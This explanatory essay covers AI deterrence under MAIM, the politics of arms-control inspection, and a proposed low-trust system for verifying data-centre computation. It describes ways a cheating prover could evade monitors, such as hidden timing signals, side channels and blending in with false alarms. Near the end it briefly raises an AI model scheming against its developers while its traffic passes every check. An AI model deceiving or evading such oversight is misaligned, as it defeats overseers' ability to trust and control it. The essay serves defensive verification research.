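Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, which did not depend on retaliation. They say sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody knows who did it. But Iran was a much weaker opponent without nuclear weapons, and by March 2026 it was at war with the United States and hitting American-owned data centres. The comparison suggests that a strong state can pre-empt a weak one, at considerable risk, but it is little guide to what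 would happen between two nuclear powers.

Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with another part of the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line. A training run that already fails several times a day for ordinary reasons could fail once more without anybody noticing a message. Sabotage that the victim can recognise sends a clearer signal but invites retaliation. (Even telling an accident from an attack may need its own arrangements between governments.)

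*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal account of why nuclear logic may not carry over. Suppose a nuclear first strike works with probability *s* and brings a gain *V* if it does. If it fails, retaliation causes damage *D*, and the strike costs *I* in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

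With a 90 percent chance of success and a cost of 10, the gain has to exceed about 22 when the damage from retaliation is 100, and about 122 when the damage is 1,000. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reluctant each side is to start one. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between racing and waiting. Waiting does not make a disaster less likely, because the rival may cause one anyway, so the expected harm is the same either way.

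Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to make holding back safer than racing, because only a state that races would provoke an attack. This works only if the attack is likely enough and damaging enough to change the racing state's mind.

### Would states hold back?

The RAND authors point out that a state loses its AI project if it gives in to the threat, and loses the same project if it races and suffers sabotage. It might as well race and hope. A small calculation shows how much more the threat needs. Suppose racing brings a gain *G* if it succeeds, sabotage stops it with probability *q*, and a stopped racer suffers an extra loss *L* that it would have avoided by holding back, such as wasted money or damage to the rest of its economy. If holding back is worth 0, it is the better choice only when

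*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*, or *L* > *G*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

The extra loss must be more than a ninth of the prize if sabotage works nine times in ten, and more than the whole prize if it works half the time. When the prize is world domination, wasted chips will not be enough, so Abecassis expects MAIM to slide from disabling AI projects towards threatening wider destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal what it was doing. They also think most states would rather live in a world where each could watch and restrain the other than in an all-out race. If so, holding back is worth more than 0, and a smaller threat is enough to deter racing. But the value of holding back depends on each state being confident that the other is holding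 back too, so this version of MAIM relies on verification.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI projects in ways that delayed them by at least six months. If it did attack, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and changing them can greatly change the result, which would be about 51 percent if each step had an 80 percent chance. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

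### A data centre doubles its power use

If satellite images showed a rival's largest data centre using twice as much electricity as a year ago, the rival might be launching a popular product that needs more chips to answer customers, or it might be making a bid for dominance. The images would show more cooling equipment and a bigger substation in either case.

Suppose the watching state had thought there was a 5 percent chance that its rival was making such a bid. It thinks power use would double in 90 percent of cases if the rival were, and in 30 percent if it were not, because AI companies are expanding anyway. The new probability of a bid is

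(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

The images have nearly tripled the suspicion, but there is still an 86 percent chance that the data centre is harmless.

Whether the state attacks depends on how large it thinks the possible losses are. Suppose it assigns a loss of 30 to attacking a harmless data centre, 40 to attacking a real bid for domination, because the rival would fight harder, and 100 to ignoring a real bid. Ignoring a harmless data centre carries no loss. The state should then attack only if the chance of a bid is above one in three, so it waits. But if it puts the loss from domination by the rival at 500, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. It would then hold back at 5 percent but attack at 14 percent. When a government attacks at such low probabilities, the data centre it bombs or hacks will usually be harmless.

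The rival's engineers would know what their computers had been doing, so they would see an unprovoked attack on a business, and possibly on payments and navigation, which Yandex's data centres handled as well as AI. Their government would have reason to retaliate and to hide its next data centre. Arnold describes a worse sequence in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it gets nervous, and so tries to attack first.

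Further evidence could prevent this. The table shows how each finding would change the 14 percent. It uses invented but reasonable figures for how much more or less likely each finding would be if the rival were making a bid.

| New finding | Likelihood if there is a bid, compared with no bid | New chance of a bid |
|---|---|---|
| A new product appears and millions of people use it | One quarter | 4% |
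| Leading researchers stop publishing and move to the site | Four times | 39% |
| Inspectors find nothing suspicious | About one tenth | 2% |

The product is evidence against a bid but does not rule one out, because the rival might be using it as cover. The inspection result assumes that inspectors would catch a real bid 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless data centre 5 percent of the time. Either finding would bring the probability back below 6 percent and remove the case for attack.

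The decision also depends on how long the watching state expects a recursion to take. If it expects many months, it can wait for better evidence, but if it expects days, it may feel it has to act on the satellite images. An attack also looks much worse if the state takes nuclear retaliation seriously. Raising the losses from attacking from 30 and 40 to 300 and 310 lifts the threshold to about 61 percent, too high for any finding in the table to justify an attack. Fear of escalation would therefore protect a real bid as well as the harmless data centre.

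Steady electricity use should not completely reassure the state either. If the rival had found a much more efficient way to train its models, as DeepSeek did, satellites would have detected no change.

### Opening up or hiding

If the rival in this example is running only an ordinary product, it has a strong reason to let inspectors in, because a clean inspection would make an attack on it less likely. Delaney thinks that under MAIM both countries would want reliable ways to check each other, because without them each would be tempted to break out first. Fear of sabotage could therefore lead countries to accept verification, which appeals to trust have not done.

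But the rival could also protect itself by making the data centre harder to find or damage. Mazarr prefers this approach to relying on threats, and proposes that the United States hide, disperse and fortify its AI projects while promising not to attack the other side's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, argues that a sturdier AI industry would make conflict less likely, as sturdier nuclear forces did in the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive version, in which the United States fortifies its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

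These proposals group together precautions that have very different effects on monitoring. Spare transformers and copies of data at other sites make an attack less rewarding without making either side harder to monitor. Secret sites make an attack harder, but they also deprive the rival of evidence that nothing threatening is going on. Once a government knows that its rival has hidden one data centre, it has to allow for others it has not found, so a clean inspection of the known sites reassures it less.

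Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of belligerent intentions. The strikes of 2026 weakened that inference by giving every operator an obvious reason to protect its buildings from drones. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reconsidering plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus that Iran has threatened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A government that built underground in response to such threats might only be trying to keep its cloud services running, but a nervous rival would see a project it could no longer watch or stop.

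Admitting inspectors is also riskier under MAIM, because they would report a data centre's weak points to a government that has threatened to attack it.

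## Why inspection can deepen suspicion

The fear that inspectors will report a site's weak points is much older than AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this fear has been the main obstacle to arms control of every kind. Access that proves a state is complying also exposes its weaknesses, so a state may turn inspectors away even when it isn't cheating, and its rival can't tell from the refusal whether it is.

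### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The inspectors would detect cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other.

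In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and it must not teach the monitoring state so much that attacking or racing becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first requirement is roughly

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

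Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitors catch an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the value of the deal that a cheater would forfeit, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 3, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.5. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors must catch at least 38 percent of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success is 30 percent, they must catch at least 76 percent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for monitors to catch half, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. A technology that lets a state break out quickly is therefore much harder to limit. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

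Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

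Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim that his government feared what inspectors would learn about its security. Coe and Vaynman's broader claim that full inspections would have prevented the war is doubtful, because Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

A state may also want to hide its weakness from its friends. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted those inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

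The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals had been resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real military secrets. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that the system could miss some violations.

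The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

How much an inspector has to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They look at how easily outsiders can tell these uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. Missile silos and biotechnology are near opposite extremes, and Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative* places the large computing clusters that train AI models uneasily between them.

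| Technology | Telling permitted from banned use | Integration into civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Fairly easy, because silos are large and fixed | Slight |
| Biotechnology | Hard, because one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Deep |
| AI data centres | Easy to find the building, hard to tell what it is computing | Deep, and some also do military or intelligence work |

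The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Commercial secrecy was one reason, along with disputes over export controls and biodefence research.

A data centre's position in the table depends on the rule being checked. An inspector could check a limit on the number of chips at a site fairly easily by counting them. A limit on what those chips may compute is much closer to the problem with fermenters, and may be even harder to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Those tools have to read something from the machine, and the owner will worry about what else they read.

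Governments can reduce how much inspection exposes by keeping different kinds of work apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring reveals less about other activities. This would help with new buildings but do little for a company that already serves customers, trains models and works for the armed forces on the same chips.

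### What a leak does to the trust threshold

The earlier calculation of how much trust restraint requires left out this drawback. There, inspectors with a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat in time reduced the required trust from about 0.83 to about 0.58. Suppose inspection also gives a hostile rival targeting information that leaves the inspected state 1.5 points worse off. A trustworthy rival learns the same things but does not use them, and a state that chooses to race admits no inspectors, so it reveals nothing.

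A state that restrains itself while its rival races now gets 0.1 × (−4) − 1.5 = −1.9 on average, instead of −0.4. Restraint is the better choice only if

4*p* − 1.9(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74. The leak has undone nearly two-thirds of what inspection achieved. If it cost more than 3.6 points, the state would need more trust with inspectors than without them.

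By the same arithmetic, raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent improves the result against a racer by 0.36 points, so it helps only if the additional access leaks less than that. A lighter inspection can be better overall. One that caught only 70 percent of cheats but leaked 0.2 points would lower the threshold to about 0.71, from 0.74 for the more thorough inspection. The missile negotiators made a similar choice when they gave up "anytime anywhere" inspections.

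These figures are based on a fixed amount of leaked information. In practice, a government has to guess how much its rival will learn, and a government that plans on zero trust will guess high.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Both countries could keep training models and would lose only the ability to surprise each other.

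To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The inspected government therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves the monitoring government with doubts. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying that led to the restrictions.

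A meter on a data centre's electricity supply, for example, reveals little about the work inside, which makes it fairly easy to accept, but it does not rule out hidden computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes how a verifier could reduce this doubt by re-running the declared work on its own hardware. The verifier would need the work itself to do this, and that may be what the prover most wants to protect.

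Better analysis does not necessarily help. According to Daley, AI tools that can find a hidden training run in a mass of records can also infer a laboratory's schedule from the same records, especially if these are combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. A government must also consider what future systems could extract from the records it hands over.

Demanding stricter verification in response to doubt is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

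No calculation could have settled the number of inspections. If, for example, instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But even with an exact figure, someone would have to decide whether a 28 percent chance was enough to deter cheating, and whether raising it to 55 percent was worth four more visits by possible spies.

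Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that science can narrow the range of reasonable standards but politicians choose among them. One dispute was over whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The method was real. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

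Coe and Vaynman answer this emphasis on domestic politics by arguing that hawks cause trouble only because intrusive inspection is dangerous. If inspection were safe, they say, the other side would accept enough of it to satisfy the hawks. That may be true of hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but inspection won't satisfy those who would oppose any agreement and use verification as a respectable reason to do so.

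Recent history also suggests that monitoring technology isn't enough. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Satellites and sensors kept improving, so worse instruments are unlikely to explain the drop. However, the count may miss agreements that relied on satellites alone, and there may have been fewer easy subjects left after the 1990s.

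Nobody has yet tried to run an inspection system for advanced AI between rival states, so Daley's loop is still a prediction based on older cases. The missile treaty shows that a government can escape the loop by asking for less. Refusing all monitoring is also dangerous. Before the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that losing the treaty's limits and information exchanges would increase mistrust and encourage worst-case planning.

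### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The missile-factory sensor did a simple version of this. For AI, MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that engineers could fit to existing data centres.

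In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that such tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing anyone's secrets, but the evidence so far supports a more modest claim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks existing chips can be used to prove facts about low-sensitivity calculations on a limited scale, but that highly sensitive ones would need much stronger security. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

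*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a related experiment in which an AI auditor answers an outsider's questions about private computer code. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, or about ten characters of text. Even that could give away the location of a secret site, because 49 bits are enough to pick out any square metre on Earth. A thousand sessions could reveal a thousand times as much. One version of the system also shows some of the data to the company that supplies the AI model, which would be hard for Beijing to accept if the company were American.

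*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of AI systems questioning one another. It finds that truthful transcripts can gradually disclose a secret, and that breaking off an exchange can also reveal information. Iraq's refusals were revealing in much the same way, because they were concentrated at the places that mattered most to Saddam's safety.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the verifier still learns whatever the statement itself reveals. If a laboratory has to prove every week that it stayed below a limit, and one week declares a large run instead, its rival learns when the run began. An agreement to give warning is meant to reveal this timing, so filtering it out would defeat the agreement.

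A neutral organisation could instead see everything and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman argue that states hesitate to allow this because the organisation might be biased and conceal cheating, or the rival's spies might penetrate it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses the risk of bias by forbidding its technical body to filter or withhold information from the United States. The United States and China would also each run their own checks. A biased official could then hide very little, but a government could receive its rival's raw data without needing spies.

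### Joint trials and agreed error rates

Technical work can start before governments are ready to negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later adopted many of its ideas. Daley suggests a similar but much faster effort for AI, in which laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists would test what each method detects, how much sensitive information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Each country could begin these tests on its own.

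The nuclear test ban is a more encouraging precedent for the science of verification than for its politics. Verification methods had been tested for twenty years by 1999, but the US Senate still rejected the test-ban treaty that year, partly because opponents said it could not be verified.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A sensible first trial might be to prove which version of a model is running. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought current methods could probably do this. Such proof would also be useful to ordinary customers, so neither government would have to admit that it was preparing for a treaty. Trials also carry a risk, because a published list of everything the monitors missed would be a guide to cheating. Daley proposes that a jointly trusted panel keep the sensitive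 methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error, though the two governments would still have to agree on whom to trust.

Before anyone knows which side will benefit, they could also agree on how large a hidden training run the system must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. A politician who later demanded 99 percent detection would have to explain why the agreed 90 percent was no longer enough.

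False alarms need an agreed limit too. Suppose monitors check 200 data centres every month and wrongly flag a compliant one 1 percent of the time. They will raise about 24 false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation, and they have a 90 percent chance of catching it, each alarm has less than a 4 percent chance of being real. An alarm should therefore lead to a second, more careful check before any retaliation. Coe and Vaynman assume no false alarms in their main model. They note that a modest number would not change the results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number grows.

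Agreed rates would not last indefinitely. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a run three years later could produce the same model with one-eighth of the computation and fall below the threshold. The parties would need to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would give opponents a chance to reopen the argument.

### When there is no shared interest

Daley concedes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The imaginary agreement assumes that each country values being warned more than being able to surprise the other. A country that expects to fall behind probably does, but one that expects a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival time to react.

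The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, goes further and doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiations. The missile treaty partly supports both sides. The Soviet Union destroyed an entire class of missiles under inspection. But the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty and did not withdraw until 2019, so detection did not bring a quick response.

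A government's interest in restraint can change. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or domestic unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Verification methods that engineers have already tested would then be useful at short notice.

Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful conclusion than Daley because their model treats arming as a pure cost, so both sides always gain by avoiding it. That assumption fits missiles better than AI, since the chips and research that might give a country a military lead also produce things people want to buy. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in their account of the 1920s. Banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made limits on armies much easier to check, but their model leaves out what the civilian economy would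 have lost.

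## Checking a data centre without trusted equipment

A government that lets a rival check its AI work wants the equipment to reveal only the information they agreed to share, but neither side would rely on chips made by the other. In 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a solution in MIRI's working paper on low-trust verification. Each side would use its own computers, and simple optical parts would let it watch every message the other side's computers sent. Engineers have tested several parts of the design, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya published the paper as a draft, partly so that specialists would find its mistakes.

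### What each side assumes about the other

The prover owns the data centre. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the agreement in secret. The verifier is a rival government, also working with its companies, that hopes to steal the prover's weights, code and training data while it checks them. Both are among the world's best hackers. Each treats any chip it did not make as hostile, even after inspecting it, because no test can rule out a backdoor.

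The agreement might require companies to report every model they train, run only models on an approved list, and keep those models away from banned uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. Cankaya considers an approved model doing banned work the hardest violation to catch, because the model, the chips and the building would all look normal. A system that could catch this should also catch unapproved models and secret training, so the design records individual jobs rather than relying on totals such as a data centre's monthly number of calculations.

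### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request enters a group of servers through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves through the same link. A network tap on that link copies the traffic. Taps are ordinary equipment, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 of them to record the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange.

Cankaya's tap does very little. It cuts the stream of data into groups of packets, without knowing where one customer's request ends and the next begins, and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short, irreversible fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. It therefore serves as a commitment, because the prover cannot later swap in different traffic that matches the same hash. (A verifier who guessed a whole group of packets exactly could confirm the guess by hashing it, so short, predictable messages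 need some random data mixed in.)

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The tap sends the hashes out of the building. Both governments store them and note when they arrived. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because it could hide a message in their last digits.
2. The prover keeps the traffic, along with a list that describes each stretch of it, for example "answer to request 4,817".
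3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to show the work behind them.
4. The prover sends the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings of the original run into a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. Each side's computer checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model on the contract again, and checks that the answer is the same.
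6. Screening software checks that the model is on the approved list and that the agreement permits the job.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short message leaves the room, and if they disagree, no verdict does.

If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the prover could have lied about the settings or run a different job, or there could have been a technical fault. The two governments would need an agreed way to find out which.

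The sealed room would hold at least three computers with different hardware and software, which might fill only three server racks. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different one. The verifier's computer would handle the prover's secret weights, but it could not send anything out unless the other computers had produced the same message. The prover's computer could not report a violation as compliant unless the verifier's computer had produced the same result.

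Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which the verifier may not be able to make domestically. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small trusted computer send the job to a fast untrusted chip without sending the answer the prover recorded. Even a compromised chip then has to do the calculation to pass, because it has no answer to copy.

### Why glass is easier to trust than a chip

The messages between these devices travel as light, and an optical splitter can copy them. The simplest type is a pair of fibres with their glass cores fused, so that part of the light passes into each. A splitter has no program, memory or transistors in which to hide a backdoor. An inspector can examine one under a microscope, and either side can demand that a randomly chosen splitter be replaced with a spare and sent to a laboratory.

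The prover puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the tap's hashes to the verifier, to get an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The prover also has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and separate machines do the complicated checking.

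The verifier must be able to send challenges into the sealed room through a path that lets nothing back out. A one-way link, or data diode, does this with a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. The prover can add splitters to check for light travelling in the wrong direction.

A malicious tap could send the correct hashes while hiding secrets in the timing or brightness of the pulses. The prover therefore passes the hashes through a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new pulses, sent at random times. The verifier can't be sure that the relay leaves the hashes unchanged, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

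The nuclear information barriers had to satisfy both sides with a single device, and after three decades of work engineers had managed this only for very simple electronics. In Cankaya's design, the only parts both sides must trust are passive ones such as glass.

Some of the electronics have precedents. The TrustGuard project built a prototype "sentry" that checks a processor's work before any output leaves the machine, and its logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The NetWarden team at Rice University built a device that removes hidden signals from the headers and timing of network packets. That device used a reprogrammable switch, though. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with, and nobody has built one yet.

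### The covert adversary

The system would check only a tiny share of the work. That could be enough against what the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the adversary has no reason to cheat when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

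If a government values a secret training run at 20 and the harm from exposure at 100, a detection chance above 20 percent is enough to deter it.

A covert adversary has to stay hidden the whole time, unlike an attacker in ordinary computer security, who needs to succeed only once. Even a 1 percent chance of discovery per day becomes a 97 percent chance over a year.

Deterrence fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. A government that expects secret training to give it a permanent lead may not fear punishment, and Cankaya accepts that penalties would have to come in time to matter. The cheater could also rehearse on a replica of the system and attempt only attacks that had worked there. One reader of MIRI's online version pointed out that the argument assumes a human adversary. An AI model scheming against its own developers might not care about later punishment, and its traffic could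 still match every hash.

### How many samples are enough

The formula for examining a sample of chips also works for jobs. If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs break the rules and the verifier picks *n* jobs at random, the chance of picking at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of jobs that break the rules | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 46,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
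| 0.1% | 63% | 99.3% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 5% | 37% |

The total number of jobs does not appear in the formula, so checking a huge data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one. But the formula uses the share of banned jobs, and even a small share of a huge total can be many jobs. In MIRI's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.01 percent is 1.7 million requests. Even with 46,000 samples a day, someone who needed only 1,000 banned answers a day would have a 0.3 percent chance of being caught on any one day, rising to about 63 percent over a year. Sampling is therefore weakest against occasional misuse of an approved model, the violation that Cankaya most wants to catch.

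Sampling works much better for detecting secret training, which takes a lot of computing time. The verifier should sample random moments of chip time rather than random jobs, because a giant training run might appear in the records as a single job. If a secret run took 5 percent of the chip time, 100 such samples would have a 99.4 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

All these figures assume that the prover's records cover every job and that the verifier recognises every violation it samples. If the banned work never passes the tap, *f* is zero and no number of samples will find it. If the screening software recognised only half of the violations, the chance of catching a 0.1 percent violation rate with 5,000 samples would fall from 99.3 to 92 percent. More samples would make up for random misses, but not for a type of violation that the software always misses. Since the prover has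 to keep the old traffic, the verifier could examine it again with better software, and a cheater would have to guess what future software might detect.

False alarms cause a different problem. If the software wrongly flagged one lawful job in 1,000, a batch of 5,000 samples would produce about five false alarms, as many as the real violations if 0.1 percent of jobs broke the rules. Readers of the draft argued that a cheater could hide among these errors until the verifier learned to ignore them. This is a strong objection to using AI inspectors to judge what a job was for, but a much weaker one to checking a model's identity or rerunning a calculation, where the result either matches or does not.

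### Computations that do not repeat exactly

A rerun is useful only if an honest prover can pass it, but the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. GPUs split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process at once.

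If the verifier tolerated small mismatches, a cheater could hide messages in them or use them to cover up extra work. *DiFR* (2025) and similar methods test whether the mismatches are small enough to have occurred without cheating. These methods can limit hidden messages but not eliminate them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to remove the mismatches altogether. Repeated runs gave identical results in almost every test when they used the same type of GPU, software, weights, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The exceptions came from programs in which several parts of a chip add to the same number in an order that changes from run to run. Most of the information needed for an exact rerun stays fixed, and the prover has to log only one extra number, the batch size, each time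 the model runs.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the same chips. In a test on one part of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. For another part of the model, it exactly matched four types of GPU. Rounding could also help the verifier catch a prover who secretly added requests to a batch, because the addition would often change the rounding of the declared answers.

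The imitation is slow, but sampling requests keeps the work manageable. Checking 3,200 requests of average length a day would take about 30 server processors, while checking 32,000 very long requests a day could take a few thousand.

A reader of MIRI's draft objected that exact repetition would require companies to freeze or constantly retest all their software. Cankaya replied that leading programs for running models already give repeatable results, and the reader conceded the point for running models but not for training them. Cankaya has not tested training, which uses more racing additions. There are repeatable alternatives to these additions, and DeepSeek has adopted them because they also make training more stable. The program that imitates GPUs does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and most leading models are of this type, using only some of their parameters for each word.

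Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns random parts of the process. It made training 11 to 36 percent slower. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. It did the reruns on special chips that users have to trust, so rival states could not adopt the system unchanged.

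### Work that bypasses the tap

A prover could try to send data past the tap by making servers emit radio waves or sound, or by varying the current in their power cables. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jammers to keep such side channels below roughly a kilobit per second, because blocking them completely would be much harder.

At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly two million words of text a day. The limit would protect well against model theft, but much less well against a hidden model that sent out only short answers or research results. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computer would handle the prover's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room is also much smaller than the data centre and easier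 to guard.

The verifier could also miss work that stays inside the servers. To look for it, the verifier could fill the servers' memory with random data and ask for random pieces back. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the right pieces come back fast enough, the memory has no room for an undeclared model. The procedure would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the solid-state drives. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

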